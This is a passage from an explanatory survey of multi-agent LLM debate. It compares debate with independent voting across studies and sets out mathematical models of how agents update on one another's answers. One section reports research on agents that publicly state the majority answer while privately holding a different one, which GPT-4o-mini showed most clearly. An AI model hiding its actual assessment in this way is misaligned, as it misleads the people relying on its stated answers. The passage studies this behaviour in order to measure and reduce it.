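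| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.1 | 72.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 80.2 | 15.6 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 83.1 | 82.3 | 20.6 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.4 | 78.8 | 16.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 13.3 |

The study concludes that debate becomes relatively more useful as problems get harder and models get weaker, but the pattern in its results is weak. The AIME set has 60 problems, so the small models' lead is about one problem and the GPT models' deficit is about two. The text also says that debate doubled the 3B model's AIME score, but the results show a rise from only 8.9% to 11.1%, even with the best arrangement.

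The results on MATH-500 are more consistent. For all six models, eight agents answering twice did better than four answering four times, which did better than two answering eight times. With the maximum fixed at 16 answers, using more agents worked better than using more rounds. The amount of computation could still differ, because debating agents also had to read one another's work and their debates stopped early if everyone agreed.

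Debate beat voting with the same number of model calls in *MADIAVE* (2025), where GPT-4o had to infer unstated attributes of products from pictures and text. Two debating agents, answering five times each, scored 87.9%, a vote over ten answers scored 86.7%, and a single answer scored 85.7%. Checking should be easy in this task, since an agent can look at the picture again when another points out a detail. The lead is small, and *MADIAVE* warns that debate uses more context.

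In logic puzzles, one agent with the right answer can sometimes persuade the rest of the group. In the Wason selection task, people see several cards and must decide which ones to turn over to test a rule. Most choose wrongly, although the right choice is easy to justify. Tak, Misu and colleagues (2026), in *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus*, ran 5,700 discussions of modified versions of the task with groups of three agents, using gpt-oss-20b and three Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters. When only one agent began with the right answer, its answer prevailed in roughly half the discussions. But when all three began with the right answer, at least one agent ended with a worse answer 35% of the time. The study compares agents before and after discussion but does not test a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

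### Fact-checking

In fact-checking, agents can compare each claim with the evidence, so exchange might be expected to do well. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) compared a vote with a more elaborate procedure at similar cost. They used 300 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims with evidence that fact-checkers gathered, and gave every method the same evidence for each claim.

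A single judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims. A vote of five readings by the same judge, with the passages in a different order each time, was right on 196. In the elaborate procedure, which the researchers call a Tribunal, two agents propose quotations for and against the claim. A program checks that the quotations are genuine, and an auditor judges what each one establishes without knowing who proposed it or what it was supposed to show. The Tribunal alone was right on only 153 to 164 claims, because it gave no verdict on almost half of them. Using the Tribunal's verdict where there was one and the single judge's verdict elsewhere gave 195 right answers, practically the same as the vote.

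Agents in the Tribunal never revise an answer after reading another agent's, so its results are evidence about dividing up the work of checking and only indirect evidence about multi-agent debate. Pavlíček and colleagues tested debate before a judge in *Debating Truth* (2025), with two agents arguing opposite sides of a claim. They report that a moderator without special training tended to give neutral verdicts even when the evidence was decisive.

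Using a larger model did not help in this case. A 27-billion-parameter judge from the same family was right on only 156 claims, because it declined to decide far more often. A larger model did help in a workshop study that Pavlíček and colleagues cite, which used multiple-choice questions answered from memory. Every arrangement of an 8B model, including debate, scored below one step-by-step answer from the 70B version. Debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting at equal computing time, a difference within the margin of error.

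### Knowledge tasks and reasoning tasks

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) recommends consensus for knowledge tasks and voting for reasoning tasks. Both methods involve discussion, so this recommendation doesn't settle when to use independent votes instead. In the consensus version, three agents talk until enough of them agree. In the voting version, they talk for three rounds and then vote. Voting took 3.4 rounds on average, compared with 1.4 for consensus.

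The table shows average scores for the smaller of their two models, Llama 3 8B, next to a single step-by-step answer.

| Task | Single answer | Discussion, then vote | Discussion to consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 53.1 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 32.2 | 31.1 | 36.0 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.9 | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 53.8 | 56.7 | 43.6 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 55.5 | 58.6 | 58.4 |
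| MuSR (reasoning) | 29.5 | 54.8 | 28.4 |

The paper's headline result is that voting improves scores on reasoning tasks by 13.2 points. Most of that gain comes from MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. The paper's appendix indicates that the 8B model often failed to follow the instructions there, both alone and in the consensus discussions. With the 70B model, which did follow them, the large gap disappeared. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the two methods tied. They differed on SQuAD 2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. Voting was better overall, but consensus was better on the unanswerable questions.

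Consensus led voting on all three knowledge tasks, but its leads on MMLU and GPQA were no larger than the variation between runs. Kaesberg and colleagues suggest that agents catch one another's factual errors when they have to agree. With the 70B model, however, discussion beat a single step-by-step answer in only a few cases, whether it ended in consensus or a vote. The results therefore offer some evidence about how to end a discussion with a small model, but very little about whether to hold one.

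### Teams of different models

In mathematics, Yang and colleagues found little sign that adding a different model helps, though it might supply knowledge the first model lacks or correct a mistake that copies of the first would all make. They combined Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on MATH-500, and the mixed teams scored roughly the harmonic mean of their members' accuracies, which was below the accuracy of Qwen alone. A weaker model got few of the problems right that Qwen got wrong, so the weaker models could correct few of Qwen's errors and could still lead it to wrong answers. At the same number of answers, a vote among copies of Qwen worked better.

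Forecasting looks more promising. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested the then-leading models GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 questions from a Metaculus forecasting tournament. Three agents made forecasts, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and revised once. The researchers scored the median forecast by log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Lower scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.693.

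| Team | Evidence | Before exchange | After exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Shared | 0.501 | 0.481 |
| Three different models | Split | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three copies of one model | Shared | 0.525 | 0.545 |
| Three copies of one model | Split | 0.517 | 0.525 |

Mixed teams improved by about 4%, and teams of copies got slightly worse. Only the first row is statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not be after the usual correction for running four tests. The split-evidence rows are weak evidence about pooling information, since the extra information did not improve forecasts even when agents worked alone. The later forecast also used more compute, at six model calls, and the study did not test whether a median of six independent forecasts would have done as well.

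Tak and colleagues attribute the effect of mixing models to the number of distinct answers a team starts with. In their logic puzzles, mixed teams began with more distinct answers, and once the researchers controlled for that number, using more models made no further detectable difference to the outcome. In groups made up mostly of Qwen3-4B, the average gain from discussion rose from 0.02 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1 when one agent was a different model, but the share of groups that finished below their best member's first answer also rose, from 27% to 41%.

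If mixed teams do better because they start with more varied answers, an independent vote among different models should provide some of the same benefit without any exchange. A mixed debate therefore has to outperform such a vote to show that the exchange itself helps.

### Deciding whether to try it

These questions help to decide whether an exchange is worth testing:

1. Can all the evidence go into one prompt? If so, put it there and vote. If not, have every agent post the facts it holds before anyone recommends an answer.
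2. Does the right answer often appear in round 0 and lose the vote? Check this on questions with known answers. On multiple-choice questions, allow for lucky guesses.
3. Could an agent that missed the answer recognize it if another agent explained it? A factorization or a detail in a picture qualifies. A half-remembered fact usually doesn't.
4. Would a better prompt or a different model achieve the same thing? Both are simpler to test than a debate.
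5. Does the exchange beat an independent vote of equal cost?
6. Do all the questions need it? In a test on StrategyQA in *Debate Only When Necessary* (2025), debating every question took six calls per question and scored 70.7%, exactly the same as a single answer. Debating only when the first answer had low confidence took about 2.5 calls and scored 71.2%.

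## How beliefs move when agents read one another

Whether an exchange helps depends on what agents do when they read an answer that differs from their own. Researchers have modeled this step mathematically in at least three ways. In the first model, reading does not change an agent's expected accuracy. In the second, it can make the group more accurate than voting would. In the third, the result depends on how often agents hide their disagreement.

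### Agents that count answers

Choi and colleagues model agents that only count. Suppose a question has two possible answers. An agent holds a number for each, say 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one, and gives the right answer with probability 3/5. When it reads the shared transcript, it adds one to the matching number for every answer there, including its own last one. (Formally, the numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a set of probabilities.) If an agent's numbers are α for the right answer and A in total, and it reads n answers of which k are right, its belief in the right answer becomes

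(α + k) / (A + n)

Suppose five agents all start with 3 and 2, a belief of 60%, and everyone reads every answer. If four of the five are right in round 0, each agent ends up with 7 and 3, and its belief rises to 70%. If only one is right, each ends up with 4 and 6, and its belief falls to 40%. On average three are right, which gives 6 and 4 and leaves the belief at 60%.

Choi and colleagues prove that, in every round, an agent's expected belief after reading equals its belief before. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is an example, since the gambler may win or lose on any given evening but the expected amount never changes.

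Vote accuracy does change. The figures below are not from the paper, but follow from applying its formula to this example.

| Right answers in round 0 | How often this happens | Each agent's belief afterwards | Chance that the round 1 vote is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 30% | 16.3% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 40% | 31.7% |
| 2 | 23.0% | 50% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 34.6% | 60% | 68.3% |
| 4 | 25.9% | 70% | 83.7% |
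| 5 | 7.8% | 80% | 94.2% |

Weighting each row by how often it happens gives an average belief of 60%, as the theorem requires, but vote accuracy falls from 68.3% in round 0 to 66.7%. A second exchange lowers it to 66.2%.

The vote gets worse because each agent's round 0 guess now affects all the others. In round 0, one agent's unlucky guess had no effect on the rest. After the exchange, all five have identical numbers, so a bad round 0 makes every one of them less reliable. A good round 0 doesn't make up for a bad one, because raising everyone's belief in the correct answer from 60% to 80% increases vote accuracy by 26 points, while reducing it from 60% to 40% lowers accuracy by 37.

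The loss is small here because the agents still answer partly at random. If they all gave the same answer while individual accuracy stayed at 60%, the vote would be right only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent.

### What the theorem requires

The proof requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, including itself. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents in a line may not. Suppose three agents in a line each start with a count of 1 for the correct answer and 1 for the wrong one. Each reads only its own answer and those of its immediate neighbors, and only the first agent answers correctly. After the exchange, their beliefs in the correct answer are 50%, 40% and 25%. The middle agent's 40% is above the three agents' average of 38.3%, so its belief will tend to fall in the next round.

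Differences between agents can also break the condition. If everyone reads everyone and all the agents' numbers have the same total, the group's average belief still stays constant. For example, an agent with 4 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one is right 80% of the time, and an agent with 1 and 4 is right 20% of the time. After one exchange, their expected accuracies are 71% and 29%, so the average is still 50%. But if the better agent holds its view more firmly, with 8 and 2, it drops only to 75% while the weaker agent still rises to 29%, and the average goes up to 52%. Exchange therefore helps even agents that only count answers, provided that the agents who are right are harder to sway.

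The counting rule is a bigger restriction. An agent in this model adds one for each answer, so it gives a careful proof and a wild guess the same weight. It also counts old evidence again in round 2, when it adds the round 1 answers as if they were new, even though they already reflect the round 0 answers.

The flat line also depends on agents choosing each answer in proportion to how many agents gave it. If each agent instead adopted the most common answer in the transcript, individual accuracy would rise from 60% to 68.3%, the accuracy of the round 0 vote, and vote accuracy would stay at 68.3%. Individual accuracy can therefore rise after an exchange simply because agents copied the result of the vote.

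### Does accuracy stay flat in practice?

Choi and colleagues report that individual accuracy was essentially flat over five rounds of debate, but their own figures show this on only some of the benchmarks. The table shows accuracy percentages for five Qwen2.5-7B agents that all read one another. The paper's series begins at round 1, so the first column uses a single agent's accuracy in separate runs as a stand-in for round 0.

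| Benchmark | Alone | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 81.4 | 54.0 | 48.8 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 87.1 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Professional medicine | 78.7 | 80.2 | 80.2 | 80.2 |
| Formal logic | 49.1 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 40.5 |
| HellaSwag | 78.8 | 79.0 | 78.8 | 78.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 81.5 | 82.3 | 82.8 | 83.4 |
| HH-RLHF | 47.7 | 46.1 | 46.0 | 45.6 |

On four of the seven benchmarks, accuracy moved by about two points or less. On formal logic, accuracy fell in every round after the first, for a total of nine points. If beliefs follow a martingale, an agent's belief on a single question can rise or fall, but over 126 questions those changes should mostly cancel.

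The largest drops were on arithmetic and GSM8K and came mainly at the first exchange, which the paper's series leaves out. Some of the drop may be an artifact, for example if agents writing longer replies reached the 512-token limit. At the first exchange, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.9% to 65.5% on GSM8K but rose from 67.7% to 71.7% on CommonsenseQA.

Choi and colleagues also tested the theorem more directly. They took the state of a debate on formal logic, ran the next round five times, and compared the average accuracy after that round with the accuracy just before it. The two differed by at most 2.3 points in all six comparisons, three for each model. This supports the theorem over single rounds, but only on one benchmark and in debates where each agent read only some of the others.

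### Agents that infer how to read the question

In the second kind of model, an argument can count for more than a vote. Estornell and Liu (2024), who introduced it in *Multi-LLM Debate*, assume that an agent's answer depends on a latent concept, an unobserved interpretation of the question. For example, a person deciding whether Reno or Los Angeles is farther west will probably say Los Angeles if they think about the coast, but Reno if they think about longitudes.

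An agent that reads other responses asks, in effect, which concept would best explain them. Its belief in a concept θ, after reading responses z₁ to zₙ, is proportional to

P(θ) × P(question | θ) × P(z₁ | θ) × … × P(zₙ | θ)

The first two factors describe what the agent would believe from the question alone. The others shift that belief toward concepts that also explain what its peers wrote. *MoLaCE* (2025), which uses the same framework, calls this shift a skew and notes that repeated or mutually consistent answers quickly dominate it.

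As a made-up example, suppose an agent thinking about longitudes answers Reno 80% of the time and Los Angeles 20%, while an agent thinking about the coast answers Reno 10% and Los Angeles 90%. An agent that has seen only the question gives the longitude concept a 40% chance and the coast concept 60%, so it answers Reno 38% of the time.

The agent then reads two answers of Los Angeles and one of Reno, with no reasons given. The Reno answer is eight times as likely under the longitude concept, but each Los Angeles answer is four and a half times as likely under the coast concept. The agent's belief in the longitude concept falls to 21%, and its chance of answering Reno falls to 25%.

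Now suppose that the Reno response quotes the two longitudes, and that such a response is 100 times as likely from an agent thinking about longitudes as from one thinking about the coast. The belief in the longitude concept rises to 77% and the chance of answering Reno to 64%, so this one argument outweighs the two votes for Los Angeles. A third bare answer of Los Angeles would lower the belief in the longitude concept to 42%.

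Multiplying the probabilities treats every response as separate evidence. If three copies of one model make the same mistake about the coast, an agent that reads them counts the mistake three times. Estornell and Liu show that when the models or their responses are similar, debate can converge on the majority opinion, even when that opinion is a common misconception. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) describes their result as a "tyranny of the majority".

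### When debate provably beats the vote

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use the same framework to reach a more hopeful result. They prove that the outcome of a debate is right more often than the initial vote, under these conditions:

- An agent is more likely to answer correctly under the true concept than under any other.
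- The question itself is more likely under the true concept than under any other.
- No agent rules out any concept from the start.
- Given the concept, responses are independent of one another, and each agent's next response depends on nothing else in the question or transcript.
- At least one round 0 response fits the true concept better than any other concept.

The last condition is reasonable, since a debate has little to build on if nobody has the right idea. The second assumes much of what needs proving. It requires the wording of a question to always point toward the right way of thinking about it, although an agent's prior beliefs can still outweigh the wording. When a question fools people, it is often because it brings the wrong idea to mind, as the one about Reno does. The independence condition is also doubtful. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail if agents copy one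 another or share strong biases, and we should expect copying after round 0.

As stated, a supporting theorem in the same paper needs a further condition. According to the theorem, agents do better after reading a set of responses that includes one favoring the true concept than after reading a set that includes none, no matter how many wrong responses come with the right one. In the example above, though, an agent that read one answer of Reno and two of Los Angeles answered Reno 25% of the time. If it had read three responses that favored neither concept, it would have stayed at 38%.

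The experimental results of Hu and colleagues only partly match the main theorem. They compared a vote of seven agents with a debate of up to ten rounds among seven agents. The agents either judged other models' answers or answered questions themselves. Debate scored higher than voting in 15 of 22 combinations of model and benchmark, lower in 6 and the same in 1. Only two of the 15 gains were larger than 2.5 points, and the debates used much more computation.

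Gemini 2.0 Flash improved on all six benchmarks. Its best result was on LLMBar, a test of judging how well responses follow instructions, where accuracy rose from 77.8% to 81.8%. The worst result was from Llama-3.1-8B on BIG-Bench, a collection of reasoning tasks, where debate scored 74.0% and the vote 81.8%. Hu and colleagues suggest that debate adds little on simpler tasks where agents already agree, which could explain a tie but not a 7.8-point loss.

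These debates also show a weakness of the counting model. On JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two responses, most groups had either none or all seven of their agents right by round 2. Agents that only counted answers would stay divided much longer. In the example where five agents start out split 3 to 2, all five agree after one exchange only 12% of the time. Real agents seem to give a majority more weight than its share of the answers.

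### Agents that hide their disagreement

In the first two models, agents say what they think. In Mansuri and colleagues' model, each agent has a private belief and makes a public statement, and the others see only the statement. An agent is withholding if it publicly states the majority's answer but gives a different one when asked in private.

In each round, an agent reads the latest statements of several others and notes the majority answer. If that answer contradicts the agent's belief, the agent withholds it with probability c. An agent that withholds its belief also adopts the majority's answer as its own belief with probability a, which the study calls internalization.

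An agent that doesn't withhold its belief states it and may then reconsider. The probability that it reconsiders is ρ times the share of statements that disagree with it. If it reconsiders, it ends up with the right answer with probability r. An agent that sides with the majority can also reconsider if it reads some dissent.

The hardest test for a group is to recover when almost everyone is wrong. Suppose 100 agents are right but face a large wrong majority. If 30 of them withhold their belief, half of those lose it (a = 0.5) and 15 keep it. The other 70 speak, and all of them reconsider (ρ = 1) because everyone around them disagrees. Of those 70, 56 stay right (r = 0.8).

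The 70 who speak also convert others. Each listener reads several speakers, so any one speaker has only a small chance of making a given listener reconsider, but each speaker has several listeners. These two effects cancel, so each speaker converts ρr = 0.8 wrong agents on average, for a total of 56. The table compares this group with one in which 70% withhold.

| | 30% withhold | 70% withhold |
|---|---|---|
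| Withhold and keep the right belief | 15 | 35 |
| Speak and keep the right belief | 56 | 24 |
| Wrong agents they convert | 56 | 24 |
| Right agents in total | 127 | 83 |

In the first group the minority grows from round to round, and in the second it dies out. For the general case, adding up the same three terms shows that each right agent leaves behind

c(1 − a) + (1 − c)(1 − ρ(1 − r)) + (1 − c)ρr = 1 − ca + (1 − c)γ

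right agents, where γ = ρ(2r − 1) is the net correction rate: the rate at which reconsidering turns wrong beliefs into right ones, minus the rate at which it does the opposite. (Converts actually appear one round late, because agents read the previous round's statements, but this doesn't affect where growth turns into decline.) The minority grows if (1 − c)γ is larger than ca, which means that c must be below the critical rate

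c* = γ / (γ + a)

With the numbers above, γ is 0.6 and c* is 0.6/1.1, or about 0.55. If agents never internalize what they say, c* is 1, and the right minority can grow at any withholding rate below 1. If reconsidering is no better than a coin flip, γ is zero or less, and a wrong group can't recover even when everyone speaks openly.

The threshold applies to groups that start almost entirely wrong. A group that already agrees on the right answer keeps it as long as γ is positive, no matter how much its members withhold. Above c*, the outcome depends on how many agents started with the right answer. The formula also assumes two possible answers, which Mansuri and colleagues describe as the worst case. When the wrong agents are split among several answers, the right answer can become the most common with fewer supporters, and the group can recover despite more withholding.

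### Testing the threshold

To estimate these rates, Mansuri and colleagues asked each agent for its answer twice in every round, once for the group to see and once in a separate request, with a promise that no one would be shown the answer. They treat the private answer as a measurement and don't claim it is what the model really believes. The agents could only recommend an answer and share at most one clue per round, so they didn't exchange free-form arguments.

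The main task was a hiring decision with the evidence split among five agents. All five read a briefing that favored the weaker of two candidates by three findings to one. Most also had private findings that were not enough to change their minds, but up to three had enough to see that the other candidate was stronger. Pooling all the findings always gave the right answer. The study used 120 such tasks and nine models, mostly small or fast versions of 2026 models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, plus the older GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x22B.

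The researchers varied how much pressure the agents were under to agree. They told some agents to state their honest answer even if it contradicted everyone else, told others that the team valued agreement and would judge them on cohesion as well as correctness, and gave the rest no instruction. Withholding was lowest with the honesty instruction, higher with no instruction, and highest with the cohesion instruction. As the model predicts, the gain from discussion (the accuracy of the final vote minus that of the round 0 vote) shrank as withholding rose further above a group's own critical rate.

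This pattern also held when the rates came from one half of the tasks and the gain from the other. Estimating both from the same conversations could by itself have produced a relationship between them.

Models that reason before answering withheld less than other models but stayed above their critical rates under every instruction. Their private answers usually moved to the majority along with their public ones, which raised a and lowered c*. When the researchers switched reasoning off, or set it to low for Gemini 3.8 Flash, the gain from discussion rose in all six models tested. Withholding didn't change consistently, but internalization fell or stayed the same and net correction rose.

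The hiring-task result does not show that agents should reason less in general. The task fixes how many agents start out right by controlling what they know, and it requires little reasoning beyond counting. On a hard mathematics problem, switching reasoning off would probably make the round 0 answers worse, and a larger gain from discussion might not make up for that.

### What the study counts as withholding

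The study counts an agent as withholding whenever it publicly states the majority's answer after privately holding a different one in the previous round. The estimated withholding rate therefore includes any agents that new evidence persuaded in the meantime, as well as those that hide a disagreement. The study also counts the persuaded agents as internalizing, because their new private answer matches their public one.

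The reasoning models usually seem to have agreed with a wrong majority because the shared evidence favored it, and the clues that would have changed their minds had not yet been shared. In most of the rounds that count as withholding, the evidence they could see supported the majority and their current private answer matched it, so they mostly weren't hiding anything. GPT-4o-mini more clearly said one thing in public and another in private.

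A follow-up experiment supports this reading. The researchers recorded their predictions and then controlled the public answers of four models. When a program replaced each agent's public answer with its private one, so that agents could not withhold their private answers, the gain from discussion rose only for GPT-4o-mini. The other three models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private.

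When the program instead replaced each public answer with the visible majority answer, the gain nearly vanished for all four. This second result is weak evidence for the theory, because the study scores a group by its public answers, and making every agent repeat the majority leaves almost no way for that score to improve.

### Other tasks, and recoveries the model misses

Mansuri and colleagues repeated the tests on three existing benchmarks. On HiddenBench, a set of split-evidence tasks, and MedEInst, where one unusual finding changes a medical diagnosis, the gain again fell as withholding rose above the critical rate. The benchmark affected how much agents withheld about as much as the instruction did. Agents withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, giving the agent a clear reason to object, and most on MedEInst, where even the decisive clue looks weak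 next to the shared case description.

On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the relationship was unclear. Net correction was negative for every model and instruction, so the critical rate was zero and the theory predicted no recovery, but discussion still produced a small gain. Mansuri and colleagues attribute this gain to wrong answers being spread over many phrases and to shared documents staying visible in later rounds.

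Simulations of the model using the estimated rates matched the real discussions when the round 0 majority was right, but predicted too few recoveries when it was wrong. Groups recovered when someone shared a decisive clue. Sharing such clues is probably the best reason to hold a discussion on these tasks, but the model leaves them out and represents only right and wrong answers.

In the model, agents reconsider because they see others disagree. But when the researchers shuffled the amount of disagreement in the transcripts, reconsidering rose in proportion to it in only a minority of settings. They therefore treat the rate γ as a record of which way beliefs moved, not as the effect of dissent.

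### The assumption that separates the models

*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two older theories are compatible. In their terms, Choi and colleagues describe a neutral regime, in which similar agents share what they already know, and Hu and colleagues describe a corrective regime, in which a correct response carries a stronger signal than the wrong ones.

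This seems correct, but the agents' similarity matters less than it may appear. Five identical agents would still move toward the truth if they gave more weight to arguments they could check. Accuracy stays flat in the counting model because the agents give true and false answers the same weight.

The withholding model makes it possible to write this difference as a number. Suppose that nobody withholds and that a share p of the agents is right. Its equations then imply that one exchange changes that share, on average, by

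γ × p × (1 − p)

If γ is zero, individual accuracy stays the same, as in Choi and colleagues' theorem. If γ is 0.6 and 60% of the agents are right, that share rises by 14 points in one round. Hu and colleagues set conditions meant to guarantee a pull toward the truth, while Mansuri and colleagues estimate γ from transcripts and allow it to be negative.

The evidence suggests that the pull toward truth varies by task. In Choi and colleagues' figures, the same Qwen model lost 14 points on GSM8K over five rounds and gained about two on CommonsenseQA. Net correction was negative throughout MuSiQue, while reading shared clues helped groups on HiddenBench. Using one of these theories to predict the result of an exchange therefore requires measuring the pull on the task at hand.

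Reading one another's answers can make agents individually more accurate but their vote less accurate. If an exchange raises the individual accuracy of five agents from 60% to 65% but leaves them always giving the same answer, the vote will be right 65% of the time, less often than the independent vote it replaced.

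## Measuring accuracy from round to round

To find out whether an exchange helps on a particular task, a developer needs questions with known answers, a record of every agent's answer in every round, and a comparison run in which the agents answer again without reading one another. The questions should resemble the ones the system will have to answer, because the effect of exchange varies widely between tasks.

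### What to record

Each answer should have its own row, with the question, the agent, the round, the answer, and the number of tokens the agent read and wrote. The full text should be saved too, so that someone can check whether the program extracted the answer correctly. If the program can't find an answer, the row should count as wrong but also be marked as unreadable.

Unreadable answers can badly distort a comparison. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) at first limited agents to 350 tokens per answer. On hard multiple-choice questions, 82% of the final answers from debating Ministral-3-8B agents were cut off before stating a choice, compared with 30% from agents that revised without seeing peers. Debate appeared to lower accuracy by 26 percentage points. Raising the limit to 1,024 tokens made every answer readable and shrank the difference to 3 points.

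### The basic measures

Here is a made-up record of five agents answering four questions before and after one exchange. The right answer is always A, and the agents appear in the same order each time.

| Question | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A A A A B | A A A A A |
| 2 | A A A B B | A A B B B |
| 3 | A B B B C | A B B B A |
| 4 | B B B C D | B B B B B |

These measures summarize it:

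| Measure | Round 0 | Round 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accuracy | 40% | 45% |
| Vote accuracy | 50% | 25% |
| Oracle accuracy (some agent is right) | 75% | 75% |
| Oracle gap (oracle accuracy minus vote accuracy) | 25 points | 50 points |
| Agreement (average share giving the most common answer) | 65% | 80% |

Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong, a net gain of one answer in 20, so individual accuracy rose by five percentage points. But neither correction changed a group answer. The vote on question 1 was already right, and the right answer to question 3 still lost three to two. The change from right to wrong, on question 2, made the group's answer wrong.

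The other two changes, both on question 4, were from one wrong answer to another. Such changes never affect individual accuracy, but they can make the right answer lose the vote if scattered wrong answers merge into one. It therefore helps to count right-to-wrong, wrong-to-right and wrong-to-wrong changes separately, and also to count the questions on which the group's vote became right and those on which it became wrong.

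### Why agreement does not measure truth

In the example, agreement rose by 15 points while vote accuracy halved. Bertalanič and Fortuna found a similar pattern when ten Qwen2.5-7B agents answered hard multiple-choice questions. An average of 90% of the agents gave the most common answer after debating, compared with 82% after revising alone. But the debating groups were right less often, 60.7% of the time compared with 66.7%.

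Agreement among agents is evidence that an answer is true only to the extent that they would have disagreed if it were wrong. *LLMs as a Jury* uses the term "shared-error floor" for the chance that every model in a group gives the same wrong answer, an error that no measure of agreement can detect. Someone who has an answer key can count these cases, so the share of questions on which the agents were unanimous and wrong is worth reporting.

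Using a panel of models from different companies may not reduce shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers and found that judges from different providers made about as many shared errors as judges from the same provider. Mixing frontier models with open-weight ones worked best among the combinations tested. The paper uses a small set of examples with trusted labels to decide how to combine the judges, because agreement alone can't show which way of combining them is more accurate.

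The agents' stated confidence isn't a good substitute either. After debating arithmetic problems, Bertalanič and Fortuna's Ministral agents gave an average confidence of 98 out of 100 but were right 14% of the time. Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, found the same weakness in a newer model. Panels of three GPT-5.5 Chat agents judged whether a text supported a claim, and their confidence after an exchange correlated at 0.69 with their confidence before it but only at 0.10 with whether they were right.

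### The no-peer control

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, ran the no-peer control alongside two kinds of exchange.

Five GPT-4o agents first answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. They disagreed on 1,048 of them. Eight of these had no later records, which left 1,040 disputed questions and 5,200 individual answers. Each agent then answered its disputed questions again in three separate requests:

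- With no peers, the agent saw only its own earlier answer.
- With peer answers, it also saw what the other four agents had answered.
- With peer answers and reasoning, it also saw how they had reached those answers.

All three prompts used the same words to ask the agent to reconsider, and none mentioned a majority or indicated whether the peers were reliable. Every request also started from the same round 0 answer, so the three conditions differed only in what the agent could read.

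| | Round 0 | No peers | Peer answers | Peer answers and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disputed answers that changed | – | 37.0% | 46.8% | 50.6% |
| Individual accuracy, disputed questions | 36.9% | 42.2% | 44.5% | 45.9% |
| Vote accuracy, all 4,900 questions | 76.22% | 77.35% | 77.18% | 77.35% |
| Tokens per question | 3,500 | 4,469 | 4,522 | 7,019 |

With no peers present, 37% of the answers changed. In the peer-answers condition, 2,436 answers changed, and 1,342 of those also changed when the agent reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer. Without this control, it would be easy to attribute all 2,436 changes to the peers.

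Hao and colleagues then looked at the 3,277 answers that stayed the same without peers. When the agent saw its peers' answers, it switched to one of them in 960 cases (29.3%), which the paper calls strict conformity. In another 487 cases, it switched only when it could also read the peers' reasoning. The table shows the direction of the changes in each group.

| Type of change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to wrong |
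|---|---|---|---|
| Changed with no peers | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Stable alone, moved to a peer's answer | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Moved only after reading peers' reasoning | 166 | 146 | 175 |

The effect in the last row is slightly harmful on balance, but reasoning also changed what the agents in the other two rows did. Overall, individual accuracy was 1.4 points higher with reasoning than with bare answers. The paper separately tested which kinds of made-up argument persuade agents.

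### What the conformity rate leaves out

The 29.3% probably overstates the peers' influence. Suppose an agent ignores its peers and picks B or C at random every time. If it answers B in round 0 and again in the no-peer control, it still has a 50% chance of answering C in the peer condition, where it would count as conforming if any peer had answered C. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that using a single no-peer request may miss some real conformity, but it can also count random changes as conformity.

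Running the no-peer control twice would help correct this. Some answers that stay the same in the first control will move to a peer's round 0 answer in the second, even though the agent hasn't seen it. The share of these answers that move is the rate expected by chance, which a researcher can subtract from the conformity rate.

The rates of harmful and beneficial adoption also depend on which answers we count. Of the 3,277 stable answers, 1,466 were right, and 20% of these changed to a peer's wrong answer. The other 1,811 were wrong, and 19% of these changed to a peer's right answer. However, those 1,811 include 891 cases where no peer had a right answer for the agent to adopt. Among the 920 cases where at least one peer was right, 38% changed to the right answer.

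This comparison still isn't quite fair, because agents with the right answer more often had peers who agreed with them, which made them less likely to change. After adjusting for the number of supporting peers, Hao and colleagues found harmful adoption in 24% of cases and beneficial adoption in 33%, so these GPT-4o agents were somewhat more likely to adopt a right answer than a wrong one when both were available.

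### Following the gains through to the vote

On the disputed questions, agents that read their peers' reasoning gave about 190 more right answers than agents that reconsidered alone. Vote accuracy was exactly the same. Counting the votes that changed shows how this happened:

| Comparison | Votes newly right | Votes newly wrong | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| From round 0 to reconsidering with no peers | 130 | 75 | +55 |
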